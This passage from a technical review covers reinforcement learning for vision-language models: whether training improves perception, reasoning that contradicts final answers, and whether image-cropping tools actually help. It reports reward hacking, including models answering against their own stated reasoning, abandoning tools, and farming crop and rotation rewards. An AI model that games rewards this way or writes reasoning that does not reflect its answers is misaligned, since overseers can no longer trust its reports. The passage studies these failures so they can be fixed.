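| Real diagrams | +23.8 | 100% | +3.6 |
| Captions | +17.1 | 72% | +3.7 |
| No image | +13.7 | 57% | +4.4 |
| Gray canvas | +12.5 | 52% | +3.2 |

Training on gray canvases produced about half the gain of training on real diagrams. For a seven-billion-parameter model, it produced 78% of the gain (95% confidence interval, 64% to 92%), though this comparison used one training run on each kind of image.

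Most of the gray-trained models' gain disappeared without the diagrams at test time, so the models were still using images, even though they had not learned from any during reinforcement learning. They may have become better at applying theorems or finishing calculations, which helps once they have the numbers from a diagram. Learning to write readable answers doesn't explain the whole gain, because gray training still produced 51% of the real-diagram gain on the 497 problems where the untrained model's answer was already readable.

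A rising score on visual questions is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to see better. The team used pairs of coordinate plots to check which skills had improved. Both plots in a pair have the same question but different right answers, and the model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that ignores the image scores zero because it gives the same answer twice.

For the three-billion-parameter model, the results depended on whether the plot marked the point to read. When an arrow marked it, training on real diagrams and training on gray canvases improved accuracy by nearly the same amount, 14.3 and 13.8 percentage points. When the question only named the point and the model had to find it, training on real diagrams raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, while training on gray canvases lowered it by 2.8. Training on real diagrams taught the larger model a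 little about finding points, raising its accuracy by 3.5 percentage points.

### Higher scores but worse at finding points

Ye and colleagues ran a longer experiment twice, for 400 steps each time, and trained the vision encoder as well. Training on real images eventually made the smaller model worse at finding named points.

| | Geometry problems | Finding a named point |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.5% | 45.5% |
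| Step 100 | 43.1% / 42.8% | 47.7% / 46.5% |
| Step 200 | 48.3% / 49.6% | 45.0% / 44.7% |
| Step 400 | 43.6% / 45.3% | 40.7% / 41.3% |

Between steps 100 and 400, the geometry scores held up while the scores for locating points fell by 7.0 and 5.2, to below their starting level. Someone choosing a checkpoint by its geometry score would not notice this decline.

The cause of the loss isn't clear. Besides running longer and training the encoder, these experiments used a different selection of problems and added a format reward. No gray-canvas run used the same settings, so the loss might have happened without real images too.

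Some related errors don't depend on real training images. The three models trained on gray canvases for 100 steps each failed 45 to 51 of the plot pairs that the untrained model had solved. All three failed 40 of the same pairs, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. The most common mistake was answering 1 when the right answer was −1. Lengths and angles in geometry problems are usually positive, so training on them might have encouraged the models to drop minus signs. For 29 of the 39 shared wrong answers, at least one model trained on real diagrams made the same mistake.

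### Questions that require looking

Ye and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by changing the questions, while keeping standard GRPO and a reward for correctness and format. They wanted questions that a model couldn't answer without the image but could already answer correctly some of the time with it, so that rewards would vary within a group.

The K8 plot and its twin, in which K8 moves from (−1, −1) to (6, −1), come from the training set built for the paper. The question is the same for both plots and doesn't name K8, so the model can't infer from the wording whether the answer is −1 or 6. To earn the reward on both, the model has to find the lowest point and read its position.

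In some pairs the target moves, in others a different point becomes the lowest, and in the rest the change doesn't affect the answer. A model that answers differently whenever the picture changes will therefore fail some questions.

Training scores the twins separately, so a fixed guess could occasionally earn reward, but this almost never happened. Before training, the team had a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model try each question 16 times without its image. Only 133 of 46,080 attempts (0.3%) were correct. With images, the model answered most questions correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. In the simple model from earlier, this means that $\varepsilon$, the chance of a right answer from an insufficient perception, is close to zero, which is where good perception has the greatest advantage over guessing.

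The training set had 2,880 prompts about plots with 8 or 12 points. Half asked for a coordinate and half for the label of the point that fit the description. The team then tested the model on new plots with 20 points. The table compares three versions of the coordinate question. Only the first version appeared in training.

| What the model receives | Untrained | Gray canvases, 30 steps | Real images, 30 steps | Real images, 100 steps |
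|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description, such as "the lowest point" | 42.5% | 38.5% | 74.0% | 87.5% |
| The point's name | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| The point's name and an arrow marking it | 61.0% | 64.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |

Accuracy on the hardest version rose from 42.5% to 87.5%, and the model also improved on the two versions it hadn't trained on. A run with a different seed reached 89.5% after 100 steps. The vision encoder stayed frozen, so the improvement came from better use of the same visual information. This fits the probe results of Zhang and colleagues.

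### Testing where the improvement came from

Replacing the test images with gray canvases reduced accuracy on the 20-point plots to zero, so the trained model was using the images. To test whether it had also learned from images, Ye and colleagues compared three kinds of training on the same questions, with three seeds each. The table shows the range of results after 30 steps.

| Training input | Correct answers in training | Correct answers on new 20-point plots |
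|---|---|---|
| Real images | 97–99% | 73–76% |
| Real images with captions | 97–99% | 51.5–57% |
| Gray canvases | 2–5% | 35–42% |

Gray-canvas training did not improve on the untrained model's 42.5%. The model earned almost no reward for correct answers during this training, so it had little to learn from. The result shows that the questions have no easy shortcut, but leaves open what a model learns when it does earn reward through one.

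The runs with captions are a better test of that. They used the same images, questions and reward, but each prompt also included a description of the plot, written by a larger model that wasn't given the question. The models earned nearly full reward, but when the team tested them without captions, they had gained an average of 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for models trained without captions.

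Some improvement is unsurprising, because the captions didn't contain every answer. Given only the captions, the untrained model could answer 58.0% of the questions about 8-point plots and 44.5% of those about 12-point plots. The models probably still needed the image for many of the rest. More complete captions might have reduced the gain further.

### How this compares with process-level supervision

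This approach is the main alternative to process-level supervision for teaching models to use images. Process-level methods keep the questions and change the reward. Visionary-R1, for example, rewards captions that contain enough information to answer the question. Ye and colleagues keep the answer-only reward and make it hard to earn without reading the image. Their method needs no judge or reward model that the trained model could learn to exploit. The program that draws the plots also supplies exact answers with almost no extra work.

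The team also mixed these questions with ordinary ones from ViRL39K and trained the seven-billion-parameter model for 30 steps on each mixture, using the same number of prompts each time. The gains below are on a separate set of 20-point plots.

| Share of constructed questions | Gain on new plots | Accuracy on held-out ViRL39K questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 50.9% |
| None | −1.0 | 54.8% |
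| One third | +27.5 | 51.9% |
| Two thirds | +27.0 | 52.2% |
| All | +33.0 | 41.9% |

Training only on constructed questions made the model worse at ordinary ones and lowered its MathVista score from 68.2% to 53.2%. When one third of the training questions were constructed, the model kept most of the gain on plots and scored 69.6% on MathVista, about the same as before training. However, it missed most of the improvement on ViRL39K that ordinary training had brought. Each mixture was tested in only one training run.

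Better questions don't remove misattribution within a response, because rollout D's correct reading of K8 would still be penalized. They work by making correct readings earn much more reward than guesses on average. Rewarding the readings directly would be easy on these plots, because the program that draws them has the coordinates of every point. Ye and colleagues didn't test such a reward, so we don't know whether it would speed up learning or raise final accuracy.

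The larger limitation is that the evidence comes from constructed scenes, mostly coordinate plots. The improvement carried over to an older set of coordinate questions, where the share of pairs with both answers correct rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. On separate tests with tables and differently drawn plots, accuracy changed by at most 5.3 points, although the table test left little room for improvement. Training on constructed questions also doesn't always succeed. Four versions of training on a different constructed set made the smaller model better at reading marked points but not at finding named ones.

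Applying the idea to photographs would be harder. A program can move K8 and compute the new answer, but changing one relevant fact in a photograph without leaving other clues takes careful editing or a well-matched second photograph. Developers would also have to measure how often a model can answer without the picture, because they couldn't rule out shortcuts by design.

For audio, Ye and colleagues propose questions that depend on a difference in sound that a transcript leaves out. For instance, the speaker's tone could make the same words sincere in one recording and sarcastic in another. Their own experiments cover only images.

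## Correct answers that contradict the model's stated reasoning

A model can also give a final answer that does not follow from the reasoning it wrote. This is called reasoning-answer inconsistency. In one example from *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade et al., 2026), the model reasons toward "lamp" and then answers "box". The response earns full reward because "box" is correct.

Inconsistency is different from describing the image wrongly. In another of their examples, the picture shows three giraffes, but the model wrote that there were two and then answered three. The table compares that response with the other possible combinations.

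| Reasoning concludes | Final answer | Consistent | Describes the image correctly | Earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two | Two | Yes | No | No |
| Two | Three (the actual response) | No | No | Yes |
| Three | Two | No | Yes | No |

Kancheti and colleagues score consistency and grounding separately. One judge reads only the text and decides whether the answer follows from the reasoning, so reasoning that concludes "two" followed by the answer "two" counts as consistent. A second judge checks each sentence that makes a claim about the picture against the picture itself. The grounding score is the share of these sentences that are accurate.

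### How the shared advantage rewards a mismatch

Suppose a model answers the lamp-or-box question five times, always in the right format.

| Rollouts | Reasoning concludes | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Box | Box | 1 | +1.22 |
| One | Lamp | Box | 1 | +1.22 |
| Three | Lamp | Lamp | 0 | −0.82 |

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the second rollout's argument for the lamp gets +1.22, the same as the first rollout's argument for the box. This is reward misattribution, because the argument for the lamp gets credit for an answer it didn't support.

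Responses that argue for the lamp still have a negative average advantage (−0.31) across the group, since most of them ended in the wrong answer. But training also changes which answer the model gives after such an argument, making "box" more likely and "lamp" less likely. The model can therefore earn more reward either by fixing its reasoning or by learning to answer against it. The second may be easier because, as Wen and colleagues point out, a few answer tokens are usually much easier to produce than a long chain of correct reasoning. Once the model answers "box" every time, all five advantages are zero and training no longer discourages the argument for the lamp.

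### How often it happens

Kancheti and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 45,000 worked examples of spatial reasoning, then trained it with GRPO on about 49,000 multiple-choice questions, rewarding correctness and format. Over 1,000 steps of GRPO, average accuracy on seven spatial benchmarks rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, while the share of inconsistent responses rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. On MindCube, which asks about scenes shown in several images, 57.1% of responses were inconsistent after training.

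These rates include wrong answers, so they don't show how often faulty reasoning earned reward. They also depend on GPT-5.4, which was instructed to count ambiguous reasoning as inconsistent. The team reports near-perfect agreement between judges, but only for the separate task of marking final answers right or wrong.

In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined whether the reasoning or the final answer is wrong when the two disagree. They trained four Qwen models of two to seven billion parameters on spatial questions, mathematics and visual puzzles, and had GPT-5 judge about 719,000 responses from different stages of training. Inconsistency persisted throughout training and often got worse. It was more common in mathematics and puzzles than in spatial questions. In inconsistent responses, the final answer was right more often than the answer implied by the reasoning.

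In their results on PuzzleVQA, a set of visual pattern puzzles, 12.9% of the newer seven-billion-parameter model's responses gave a right answer that contradicted the reasoning, and 3.6% gave a wrong answer that contradicted it. When the answer is right, reasoning that reaches a different conclusion must be wrong. Where the two conflicted, the reasoning could therefore have been right in at most 3.6% of all responses, compared with 12.9% for the answer.

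Cao and colleagues also count reasoning that reaches no conclusion as inconsistent, so not all of these responses contain a contradiction. Their smallest model was inconsistent on every PuzzleVQA question, yet got 51.1% of them right, probably because it wrote reasoning too empty to support any answer. Some responses do clearly contradict their reasoning. For example, when asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera, one model concluded that the trailer was closer and then correctly answered "traffic cone".

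*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) found the opposite pattern in Video-R1, a model for video questions. On MMVU, a test of specialist knowledge about videos, 18.4% of its responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, while only 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a correct answer. For these mismatched responses, the shared advantage would mostly penalize sound reasoning. However, Video-R1 answered 62.9% of the questions correctly, so about half of its wrong answers would have followed correct reasoning, which is surprisingly high. Either the model often chose the wrong option after working out the answer, or the assessment of its reasoning was too lenient.

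### Shuffling the answer options

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on the order of the options. They kept the video and the model's written reasoning fixed, shuffled the options, and had the model answer again. The shuffling score is the share of questions on which it chose the same option both times. They also used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether answers followed from the reasoning. The table gives both measures, in percent.

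| Training | Judged consistency, MathVista | Judged consistency, MMVU | Shuffling score, MMVU | Shuffling score, VideoMME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.2 | 82.3 | 31.4 | 12.5 |
| Then GRPO | 81.3 | 79.7 | 49.8 | 25.6 |
| Then GRPO with a shuffling reward | 87.5 | 82.8 | 74.6 | 29.6 |

GRPO slightly lowered judged consistency but improved the shuffling scores. Human reviewers also found a small decline in consistency, from 44 to 41 of 50 responses on MathVista and from 43 to 41 of 50 on MMVU. Kancheti and colleagues measured a much larger change.

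The two measures can move in opposite directions because the shuffling test doesn't really measure whether an answer follows from the reasoning. As Huang and colleagues explain, the fine-tuned model's reasoning often ended with a letter, such as "the answer is (C)". A model that follows this text still answers C after shuffling, when C is a different option, and fails the test. A model that ignores the text and answers from the video can pass.

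When the test is used as a reward, the training method adds 1 point if both answers are correct, 0.9 if exactly one is, and 0.3 if the model chooses the same wrong option twice. Sound reasoning that first leads to the wrong option but then to the right one after shuffling therefore earns 0.9 instead of nothing. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on video benchmarks and 1.5 on mathematics, and used about 24% more GPU time.

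### A bonus for reasoning that supports the answer

Chen and colleagues, whose GRPO model suggested moving a golf ball to the tee and then chose the answer about hitting it, judged only 57.9% of that model's responses consistent. Their method, GRPO-CARE, adds a bonus for consistency without anyone having to label the reasoning:

1. Sample a group of responses and score each for correctness and format, as usual.
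2. Select the responses with correct answers.
3. Give a reference model the video, the question and a response's reasoning. Compute the average probability it assigns to the tokens of that response's answer, and cap it at 0.95.
4. Average these probabilities over the selected responses and subtract 0.01. Any selected response at or above the result earns a bonus of 0.5.
5. Add the bonus to the reward, compute the advantages and update the model, without the usual penalty for drifting from a fixed reference copy.

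The reference model starts as a copy of the model in training. Every ten steps, it moves 0.5% of the way toward the current version. If the reasoning supports "lamp", the reference model should assign "box" a lower probability, and the response should not receive the bonus.

In the group of five above, the rewards become 1.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0, apart from the format term, which cancels. The consistent response gets an advantage of +1.58. The inconsistent one gets +0.79, so its argument for the lamp still gets credit, but less than before.

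The bonus makes a bigger difference when all five answers in a group are right. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from such a group. With the bonus, if four responses earn it and one doesn't, the four get an advantage of +0.5 each and the inconsistent one gets −2. Training can therefore keep improving the reasoning after the answers have become reliable.

Consistency rose from 57.9% to 82.4%, and accuracy on new tasks in new surroundings rose from 46.7% to 53.4%. The bonus accounts for only part of these gains, since removing the drift penalty without adding the bonus raised consistency to 70.0% and accuracy to 51.3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty constrains the reasoning more than the answer because the reasoning is longer, which would let the answer change while the reasoning stays much the same. A version that penalized drift in the reasoning and the answer separately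 reached 76.8% consistency, which supports this explanation. But 30% of responses were inconsistent without any drift penalty, so the penalty can't be the only cause.

One weakness is that the reference model also sees the video, so it may assign the right answer a high probability even when the reasoning contradicts it. Because the reference model is gradually updated to follow the model being trained, it could also learn to ignore the reasoning.

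In another version, the reference model wrote its own answer from the reasoning, and the response received extra reward if that answer was correct. Consistency was higher, at 86.4%, but accuracy was four points lower than with the bonus.

### Consistency and grounding as constraints

Faithful GRPO sets minimum levels for consistency and grounding and raises the weight of whichever falls short. It uses three scores:

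- $R_C$ is 1 if a judge finds that the answer follows from the reasoning, and 0 otherwise.
- $R_S$ is the share of the response's visual claims that a second judge finds accurate.
- $R_G$ measures how well any boxes drawn in the reasoning match the correct regions of the image.

With $R_{\text{task}}$ for the ordinary reward for correctness and format, the goal is

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[R_C]\ge\tau_C,\quad\mathbb{E}[R_S]\ge\tau_S,\quad\mathbb{E}[R_G]\ge\tau_G$$

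Kancheti and colleagues set $\tau_C$ and $\tau_S$ to 0.95 and $\tau_G$ to about 0.7. A standard technique, Lagrangian relaxation, turns these constraints into a single objective in which each one has a weight $\lambda_k$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}}]+\sum_{k\in\{C,S,G\}}\lambda_k\big(\mathbb{E}[R_k]-\tau_k\big)$$

Training alternates between improving the model and adjusting the weights. After each batch, it compares the average score $\bar c_k$ with the threshold:

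$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\text{clip}\big(\lambda_k+\eta(\tau_k-\bar c_k),\,0,\,\lambda_{\max}\big)$$

Each constraint's weight starts at 1 and rises while the model violates the constraint, up to a maximum of 5. With $\eta$ = 0.05, $\lambda_C$ rises by 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.74) = 0.0105 if 74% of the correct answers in a batch are consistent, and falls by 0.0015 if 98% are.

The last step combines the scores into an advantage for each rollout $i$:

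$$A_i=A_i^{\text{task}}+\sum_{k\in\{C,S,G\}}\lambda_k A_i^{k}$$

Each $A$ on the right is a separate advantage, computed from one score in the usual way. Computing them separately helps because it gives every score that varies a similar scale, so large differences in one can't drown out small differences in another. A score that is the same for the whole group still cancels, because its separate advantage is zero, although Kancheti and colleagues say the separation prevents this.

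Consistency and the accuracy of visual claims count only when the answer is correct. Otherwise the model could satisfy both constraints with coherent, accurate reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. For example, a response that argues for the lamp and answers "lamp" is consistent even if the lamp is the wrong answer. Cao and colleagues' consistency reward doesn't have this restriction. When GPT-4o-mini assigned the reward, 22.1% of responses to a set of spatial questions were consistent but wrong, compared with 19.0% when a small classifier did.

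A drawback of this restriction is that the consistency score gives no credit for correct reasoning when the model then gives the wrong answer, a pattern that Huang and colleagues often found in Video-R1.

### Results and simpler alternatives

Kancheti and colleagues also tried putting the consistency and box scores directly into the reward. With $a$ for correctness and $f$ for format, the added and multiplied versions were

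$$\tfrac13\big(a+aR_C+fR_G\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12\big(aR_C+fR_G\big)$$

The table shows average results on the seven benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Scores added to the reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Scores multiplied into the reward | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Separate advantages, consistency only | 66.2% | 0.5% |
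| Separate advantages, all scores, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Faithful GRPO (all scores, adaptive weights) | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Faithful GRPO reduced inconsistency to 1.7% and raised the grounding score from 72.7% to 86.0%. A Qwen judge provided the scores during training and GPT-5.4 did the final evaluation, so these gains don't just reflect training against the judge used for testing.

Simple addition did better than the team's description suggests. It removed most of the inconsistency, and the 0.2-point loss of accuracy is too small to mean much. Multiplication did worse on both measures. It gives no correctness reward for a right answer with inconsistent reasoning, so the model has less incentive to get the answer right.

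The adaptive weights weren't necessary for consistency, since fixed weights left slightly fewer inconsistent responses. They may have improved accuracy, but the 0.9-point difference could easily be noise. Separate advantages probably contributed more, and Cao and colleagues' results support this. On PuzzleVQA, adding their consistency reward to the ordinary reward cut inconsistency from 16.3% to 0.6% but lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 75.3%. With separate advantages, inconsistency was 3.4% and accuracy was 76.6%.

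Faithful GRPO still gives each response a single advantage, so if the model describes the picture correctly and then draws one bad conclusion, the penalty for inconsistency applies to the description too. Scoring each step could make the penalty more precise, although one study discussed later found that step-level scoring didn't reduce inconsistency.

### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

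The written reasoning may not be the computation that produced the answer, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that training has reinforced a bad way of answering. The model might choose "box" from the image while its written reasoning supports "lamp". The reward then correctly reinforces the internal computation that chose "box". It also reinforces the faulty text, but this does little harm to accuracy if the answers don't depend on the text. The text could even have helped despite its wrong conclusion, if describing the two objects led the model to attend to them.

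Testing this requires changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, did so with text models. They cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and computed

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

Here $T$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $p_k$ is the probability of the model's eventual answer after $k$ of them, and $p_T$ is that probability after all $T$. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and increases as the difference between them grows. A score near zero means the model had effectively chosen its answer before writing most of the reasoning.

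The team trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithms, rewarding only its answers. The score fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. They then trained models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning had little effect on the answer and was too vague for another model to use, these models did about as well as those trained to reason. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason were about 18 points more accurate.

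The accuracy figures from Kancheti and colleagues fit this explanation. The original Qwen model scored 64.2% when it answered directly and 59.7% when prompted to reason first. It scored 57.7% after fine-tuning on worked reasoning, then about 65% after GRPO, close to the original model's score when answering directly. GRPO may have partly taught the model to answer from the image despite its written reasoning. If so, researchers should find that answers contradicting that reasoning tend to match the original model's direct answers.

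Even with a consistency reward, a model could choose its answer first and write reasoning to fit, and a judge that only compares the two would approve. The drop to 1.7% shows that the text now agrees with the answer, which helps anyone who relies on the text to check it. Showing that the reasoning produced the answer would take a test like the one Yu and colleagues used. When they added their score to the reward, the score rose without loss of accuracy, but they tried this only on text models.

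### Whether rewarding answers improves the reasoning anyway

Wen and colleagues proved that GRPO favors correct reasoning on average if correct reasoning has a higher chance of reaching the right answer ($\alpha$) than incorrect reasoning does ($\beta$). The proof doesn't depend on whether the input is text or images, so it also applies to multimodal models on any question where $\alpha > \beta$. For a question about an image, correct reasoning must include reading the image correctly.

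The effect can be much weaker, though. Even in mathematics, Wen and colleagues found that flawed reasoning can reach the right answer by luck, especially on hard problems with simple answers. In a multiple-choice question about an image, a model that misperceives the image can still answer correctly by guessing among a few options or by looking at the image again when it answers. Both raise $\beta$, and the closer $\beta$ gets to $\alpha$, the less training favors correct reasoning.

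Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall during training as the model unlearns false associations. But the growing inconsistency in multimodal models suggests that $\beta$ can rise instead, because training also teaches the model to give the right answer after wrong reasoning. The reward then does little to correct the reasoning.

Cao and colleagues' results are mixed on whether rewarding correct answers favors consistent reasoning. For their newer seven-billion-parameter model, trained without a consistency reward, consistent responses were right more often than inconsistent ones on four of five benchmarks. On the fifth, PuzzleVQA, 75% of consistent and 78% of inconsistent responses were right, so rewarding correct answers would have done little to favor consistency. However, these figures combine easy and hard questions, while GRPO compares responses to the same question.

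Wen and colleagues found evidence that reasoning in text models improves during training. They fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on responses from different stages of training, and responses from later stages produced better models. The copy fine-tuned on the final model's responses was nearly as accurate as the final model. But after 400 steps, for a typical question the model had mastered in training, only about 70% of its correct answers had fully correct reasoning.

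For multimodal models, there is stronger evidence that answers become less consistent with the stated reasoning than that reasoning as a whole gets worse. Kancheti and colleagues report a grounding score of 72.7% after ordinary GRPO but none from before it, so the model's descriptions of images could have improved during training even as its answers contradicted them more often.

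## Credit for image tools that did not help

Some multimodal models can manipulate an image while they reason about it. The most common tool crops and enlarges part of the image, which helps when a question depends on a detail too small to read at normal size. The model writes the coordinates of a box, and a program returns the enlarged crop. The model can then crop again or answer. Some models instead write short Python programs, which can also rotate an image or raise its contrast. OpenAI's o3 popularized the approach in 2025, and open models such as DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and Mini-o3 use it too.

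Developers mostly train these models by rewarding correct final answers, sometimes with a bonus for using the tool. Suppose a question asks for the color of a distant boat. The model zooms in on empty water, then answers "red", which it could already tell from the full picture. If "red" is right and other rollouts fail, every token gets a positive advantage, including the coordinates of the useless crop. The same happens if the model zooms in on a different, blue boat and still answers "red". But if it zooms in on the right boat and then names the wrong color, training makes that good crop less likely.

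Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, measured how often correct answers come with irrelevant crops. They used V\*, a set of 191 questions about small objects in high-resolution photographs, and had GPT-4o judge whether each crop showed an object the question asked about. A response passed if at least one crop did. Among correct answers, 57% of DeepEyes's and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's passed. These figures may overstate how often the tool helped, since a model might crop the right object after already recognizing it.

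### Whether the gains come from the tool

Accuracy usually rises when developers train a model to crop images, but the model may just be getting better at answering visual questions. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects. The team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with the crop tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had some. They trained both models on about 15,000 questions and rewarded only the final answer. They then tested 21 checkpoints of each model on six benchmarks, with and without the tool.

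If $G$ is accuracy with the tool minus accuracy without it, then

$$\text{change with tool} = \text{change without tool} + \text{change in } G$$

The team added up the size of each term on the right over all of training. The change in $G$ made up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. These figures ignore direction, so they don't measure how much of the improvement came from the tool. For Qwen3-VL, $G$ shrank because accuracy without the tool rose faster than accuracy with it.

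A control run supports the conclusion that most of the learning had little to do with cropping. The team repeated the training and then tested the models, both without any tool. Accuracy reached 64.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and 67.8% for Qwen3-VL, compared with 63.6% and 68.1% for the models trained with the tool.

Ma and colleagues also split $G$ into questions that the model got right only with the tool available and questions that it got right only without it. The number it got right only without the tool fell steadily for both models. The number it got right only with the tool stopped growing early for Qwen2.5-VL and fell for Qwen3-VL, partly because the models could now answer more questions unaided. Training mostly taught the models not to be misled by the tool, and did little to help them solve the remaining hard questions with it.

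The team then examined questions from three benchmarks that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool both before and after training, and still failed with it. In 271 of 370 cases the final model hadn't called the tool, and reviewers judged that it should have in 82 of the 100 they sampled. In the other 99 it cropped and still failed:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The crop showed the wrong region | 52 |
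| The crop showed enough, but the answer was wrong | 37 |
| The crop showed the right region, but the detail was still too hard to read | 10 |

In nearly half of these failures, the model had cropped the right part of the image. Checking only the final answer would penalize those 47 crops along with the 52 bad ones.

### Replacing what the tool returns

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested whether models use the crops they request. They compared six models with and without the cropping tool, then replaced every crop with a random one of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. The table shows accuracy on V\* and, for random crops, the share of responses that reached the tool-call limit.

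| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes did just as well with random crops, so on this benchmark the content of its crops made almost no difference. The last three models clearly responded to the crops they received, but their drops in accuracy greatly overstate how much real crops help, since all three scored above 80% without the tool. They often detected that the crop didn't match their request and kept trying until they ran out of calls. Forcing them to answer at the limit recovered part of the lost accuracy, but they still scored well below normal.

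A finer test changes one crop at a time. Wang and colleagues stopped the model after a crop and measured the probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong one, which they call the probability gap, $g$. They then swapped in a random crop, kept all the earlier text the same, and measured again:

$$\text{Visual Evidence Gain} = g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{random}}$$

For DeepEyes, this was within 0.01 of zero for 81% of calls. The gap rose by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one. DeepEyes nearly always crops exactly once before answering, so it may just be more likely to commit to an answer after making a call. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 56% of calls had almost no effect, mostly because the model was already confident. When it wasn't, its crops helped, with an average gain of 0.55.

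The team classified a response as "calibrated" if the model wasn't confident before its first crop, at least one crop helped, and it stopped cropping in time. The next table shows how many percentage points of the tool's accuracy gain on V\* came from these responses.

| Model | Calibrated responses | Their contribution | Total gain from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 7.9% | +0.5 | 0.0 |
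| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24.1% | +3.5 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.9% | +7.6 | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 45.0% | +3.3 | +5.5 |

The definition partly explains why calibrated responses include most of the questions that the tool fixed, since a crop counts as helpful if it makes the correct option more likely. The share of calibrated responses is more informative, because it shows that most responses gained little from the tool or used it badly. Not all of the other crops were mistakes, since it can be sensible to check a detail that one is already fairly sure of, even if doing so rarely changes the answer.

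### Testing the role of answer-only rewards

Wang and colleagues suggest that answer-only training causes these problems, because a response with a useful crop and one with a useless crop earn the same reward if both reach the right answer. They call this a hypothesis, since they tested finished models that differ in their data, tools and training. To test it, researchers would train copies of one model on the same data with the same tool, vary only the reward, and repeat the audit on each copy. If the hypothesis is right, the copy rewarded only for correct answers should make more tool calls whose content doesn't matter to the answer.

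The experiment would need at least three rewards: one for the answer alone, one with a bonus for any tool call, and one that also scores what the crop shows. Some developers do reward tool use. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) lists a tool-use term in the reward for DeepEyes, the model whose tool calls were least useful in the audit. When Hou and colleagues trained a model on accuracy alone, it gradually shifted toward reasoning in text without the tool. Bonuses for calling the tool may therefore explain the useless crops better than answer-only rewards do. Auditing the starting model would also matter, because some of these habits could come from earlier fine-tuning.

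### Rewards for using the tool

Paying for tool use creates its own scoring flaws. ScienceOne AI (2026), in *S1-VL*, describes one that appeared while the company was training a 32-billion-parameter model for scientific images. The original reward was

$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{con}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{tool}}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer. The consistency score $r_{\text{con}}$ averages two judgments, one on whether the reasoning supports the answer and one on whether the last crop shows enough to answer the question. The efficiency score $r_{\text{tool}}$ was meant to discourage repeated cropping, so it gave full marks for zero or one call and lower marks for more calls.

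The model learned never to use the tool. A correct, consistent response without a crop earned the full reward of 1.0. The second consistency judgment applied only when the model cropped, so cropping once could at best match that reward, and a poor crop lowered it to 0.85.

The developers changed $r_{\text{tool}}$ to give no reward for zero calls, halved its weight to 0.1, and added a bonus of 0.1 for using the tool at least once. The model no longer abandoned the tool. This last stage of training raised accuracy on HR-Bench 4K, a test of fine detail in large images, from 86.4% to 91.4%.

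The new reward has the opposite bias, however. On a question that the model can answer without help, a useless crop earns more than no crop. A response with no crop earns 0.8, one with a useless crop earns 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.85, and one with a good crop earns 1.0. The developers say the design encourages tool use only when it improves the response, but these numbers don't support that.

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, found that their model called tools excessively. Each training question came with a list of required tools, such as rotation for an upside-down image, and a target box if the model had to crop. The model earned reward each time a crop overlapped the target box more than its best crop so far. If the overlap went from 0.50 to 0.55 to 0.57, it received credit for all three crops. Another crop could raise the reward but not lower it,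 so the model kept cropping after it had settled on the answer. It also tried rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees in turn to collect the rotation reward, and rotated images that were already upright.

Guo and colleagues added several penalties, including one for responses that make more than one call beyond the number of required tools. This limits wasted calls, but it depends on someone having listed the tools each question needs.

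### Judging each crop

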